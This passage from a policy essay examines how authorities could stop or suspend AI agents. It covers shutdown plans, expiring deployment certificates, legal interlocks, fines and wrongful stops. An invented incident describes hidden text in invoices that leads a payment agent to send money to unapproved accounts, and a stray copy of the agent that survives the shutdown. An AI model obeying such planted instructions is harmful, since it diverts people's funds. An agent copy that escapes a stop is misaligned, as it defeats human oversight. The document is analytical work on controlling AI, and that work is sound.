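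Perez proposes that, before an agent goes into service, a joint plan should bind every company needed to stop it. An authority should also have an emergency power over infrastructure firms, including cloud companies. Those companies could reply that they don't know what their customers' software is doing, and that shutting down a server may hurt unrelated customers. These are good reasons to begin with narrow measures, such as blocking one account, and to require the authority to identify the activity it wants to stop. Cloud companies should still be included, because they may be the only ones able to find a second copy of the agent.

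An authority cannot directly control weights that an anonymous person has downloaded, but it could limit what such a copy can do by requiring banks, cloud companies and other services to refuse to deal with it.

### Permits that expire and checks on every act

Most stopping rules let a system run until someone intervenes. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes the reverse. Each use of a high-risk AI system would need a digital certificate, which a hospital, port or insurer could check before running it. The system would get five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and the quality of its records. It would pass only if the lowest score reached the threshold, τ, for that country and use:

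approve if min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

Suppose every score must be at least 70 and a system scores 90, 85, 88, 40 and 92. It fails because it scored only 40 for human control, even though its average is 79. This rule is sensible because accurate answers don't make up for a missing off switch. The certificate would have an expiry date, and the issuer could suspend or revoke it if a serious incident occurred, the evidence proved false, or the system changed beyond its approved use.

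The proposal is a blueprint by a single author, who reports no trial of it. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, so the formula, read literally, would let more dangerous systems pass more easily. Presumably this is a slip and the scale should run the other way. Enforcement would rely heavily on insurers refusing to cover uncertified systems. This might work well for a hospital that needs liability insurance, but a very large developer may be able to bear its own losses.

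Revoking a certificate also doesn't stop a system unless something checks the certificate. One answer is to build the check into the processors, so that they stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews their permission. A company would find a revocation hard to ignore under this scheme. But a mistake by the office that renews permissions could shut down thousands of harmless systems. Perez notes that the scheme's value depends on who decides on renewal and on what evidence.

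*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking each action before an agent takes it. A public register would tie every agent to a legally responsible person or company. A legal interlock, which is software attached to the agent, would compare each proposed action with machine-readable contract terms, then allow it, refuse it or pass it to a human. If the contract required a manager's approval for payments above $5,000, the agent couldn't make an $8,000 payment until the manager approved it. Revoking the agent's authority would cancel its credentials and those of any agents working under it, and other participating companies would refuse to deal with them.

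Revoking an agent's credentials would limit what a surviving copy could do if a shutdown missed it. But this works only among companies that take part, and Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a copy of an open-weight model on outside hardware would escape it. A company that hasn't yet heard about a revocation might also keep accepting the agent until its credential expires, which could take up to an hour if credentials last an hour.

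The drafters of the rules can also leave things out. For example, a price cap and a list of approved customers wouldn't stop an agent from misleading those customers about the price. The claims that the system would prevent particular failures are still based on its design, and the team hasn't yet reported simulation results. Like the certificate, the interlock could help suspend an agent quickly, but a person or a statute would still have to determine when to do so.

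### An imagined service in four states

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that reads invoices and pays suppliers for 2,000 small businesses. The company uses a larger developer's model and rents servers from a cloud company. The table sets out rules for four operating states. The service, the rules and the incident that follows are invented for illustration.

| State | Trigger | Duty | Deadline | Return condition |
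|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None of the triggers below | Test the stop, and keep payment records where the agent can't change them | Test every month | None needed |
| Restricted | A bank or customer reports one unapproved payment, or the monthly test fails | Have a person approve every payment, and tell the authority and all customers | 1 hour | The company repairs the fault and files its evidence with the authority |
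| Suspended | Reports about two customers within 24 hours, or the agent uses an account nobody gave it | Stop the agent everywhere, cancel pending payments and preserve all records | 30 minutes to stop, 2 hours to confirm | The repaired version passes 3,000 trials run by an outside tester, and the authority agrees in writing |
| Withdrawn | A second suspension for the same fault within a year, or proof that the company hid a report | Close the service, cancel its passwords and give customers their records | 14 days, with the agent off throughout | A new application, as for a new service |

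At 9:00 on Tuesday a bank tells the company and the authority that the agent has paid $18,000 to an account a bakery never approved. The company has until 10:00 to put a person in charge of every payment, and it does so at 9:40. At 11:15 a second bank reports that the agent made a similar payment for a dental practice earlier that morning. The service is now suspended, so the company must stop the agent by 11:45 and confirm the stop by 1:15 p.m., even though no official has made a decision.

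The company shuts down the agent's program at 11:25. The model developer blocks the company's account, and the banks cancel the agent's passwords and hold 40 pending payments. While preparing its confirmation, the cloud company discovers that a backup system started a second copy of the program at 11:26. The copy has had no access to the model or any bank, so it has done nothing. If the company had stopped only its own server, the copy could have kept paying invoices. The company shuts it down and reports the stop to the authority at 1:00. The 2,000 businesses pay their urgent bills by hand.

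By Thursday the company has found that a fraudster hid text in the invoices telling the agent to replace the supplier's account number. The repaired program rejects any new account number until the customer confirms it by telephone. An outside tester runs 3,000 invoices with similar hidden text through the new version, and it makes no unapproved payments. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of a clean result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a higher rate is unlikely. With only 200 clean invoices, the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 1.5%. Both calculations assume that the test invoices resemble the ones a real fraudster would send. The authority approves the restart on Monday.

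The company might have argued that the dental practice had approved its payment. It would then have had a hearing within, say, three days, while the agent stayed off. If it had won, the service would have returned to the restricted state, because the bakery's report still stood.

The suspension recovered neither of the first two payments, because both had already settled. A rule requiring banks to hold the first payment to any new account for a day would probably have saved the money.

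### What a penalty is worth to the company

A large AI company may earn more by ignoring an order than it would lose in fines. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, or about $178 million a day. The table compares this revenue with the maximum penalties in existing and proposed laws.

| Maximum penalty | Amount for a company earning $65 billion a year | Equivalent in revenue |
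|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, per violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, for a later violation | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed), per day | $10 million | 6% of each day's revenue |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed), per day | $20 million | 11% of each day's revenue |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models, 3% of annual turnover | $1.95 billion | 11 days |

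These comparisons are rough because an annualised figure projects recent revenue over a whole year, and a company growing this fast will have earned much less over the previous twelve months. A fine based on past turnover would therefore be smaller than $1.95 billion.

A company might profit from defying an order under the AI Kill Switch Act if the system earned it more, after costs, than the $20 million daily penalty. For a company that barely qualified under the bill, the same penalty would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A fine tied to the system's earnings, such as twice what it earns each day, would be a better deterrent for both companies.

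The European fine is much larger at first but doesn't grow while the company refuses to comply. The American penalty would take 98 days to reach $1.95 billion.

Companies face other pressures besides fines. A court can order a company to stop and hold it in contempt if it refuses, and large customers may not want to rely on a supplier that openly breaks the law. Anthropic shut down two models within five hours in June, when the order threatened criminal as well as civil penalties. Personal liability for executives may therefore matter more to the largest companies than a bigger fine.

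### Wrongful stops

As these powers grow stronger, a mistaken order can do more harm. One example is the six-month halt to deepwater drilling that followed the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010. The order covered all drilling in water more than 500 feet deep (Russell, *Moratorium Struck Down*, 2010). Hornbeck and other companies that served the rigs sued. One group of these firms employed over 10,000 people, according to the *Order and Reasons* (2010) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana.

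The court blocked the order within four weeks because the department had assumed that every rig was equally dangerous. The department issued a replacement in July. The judge held the department in contempt and awarded more than $500,000 in legal fees, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2013. By then, rigs had left the Gulf and the companies had lost the work. A study that Perez cites estimated losses of roughly 60,000 jobs and a 71% fall in deepwater permits, though some of that would presumably have followed such a disaster even without the order.

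The Hornbeck case suggests that an order covering every frontier model because one had failed would be vulnerable in court. An order covering every copy of the failed model would have a stronger basis, because copies share the same weights and so most of the same faults, whereas two oil rigs may differ in their equipment, their crews and the rock beneath them. Copies could still differ in their safeguards and connected tools, so the authority could exempt users who showed that the fault didn't affect them.

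The case also shows that review can come too late to help. If an authority wrongly stopped all sales by a company earning $178 million a day, the company would lose about $3.7 billion in revenue during a three-week review. Having to pay billions in compensation, though it might seem fair, could make officials too timid to act on good evidence. Narrow orders and reviews that take days would limit the damage without discouraging officials from acting.

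Even a justified stop can harm users. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service when an AI system stops, enough to sort emergency patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. The duty should cover only the minimum because keeping trained people available costs money. The authority also needs to be able to delay a stop, as the nuclear regulator does when it briefly declines to enforce a shutdown. For example, the authority could give a hospital an hour to call in extra nurses.

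If reports lead to suspensions, companies also have a reason to hide incidents. Suppose a system earns $20 million a day and an honest report would bring a ten-day suspension, costing $200 million. If the company stays quiet, there is a 25% chance that the incident comes out anyway. It would then face the same suspension and a fine:

expected cost of hiding = 25% × ($200 million + fine)

Under California's maximum fine of $1 million, hiding an incident costs a company about $50 million on average, a quarter of the cost of reporting it. The fine would have to exceed $600 million to make reporting cheaper. If a company that reports promptly instead faces only a restriction that costs it 10% of its revenue for ten days, reporting costs $20 million, which is less than hiding the incident even with the $1 million fine. Some incidents are too serious for that leniency, so it should depend on the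 danger as well as on how promptly the company reported.

Lawsuits give companies another reason to keep quiet. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving its models, including the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Blycha and colleagues. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it made misleading statements about safety. OpenAI had published a detailed technical report on the intrusion in August, and other developers may decide it is safer to publish less.

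The law can make it riskier to hide a change of state by protecting people who report it. California and Connecticut forbid developers of frontier models to retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. In the invented payment service, the banks also make hiding riskier, because they are outside the company and report to it and the authority at the same time.
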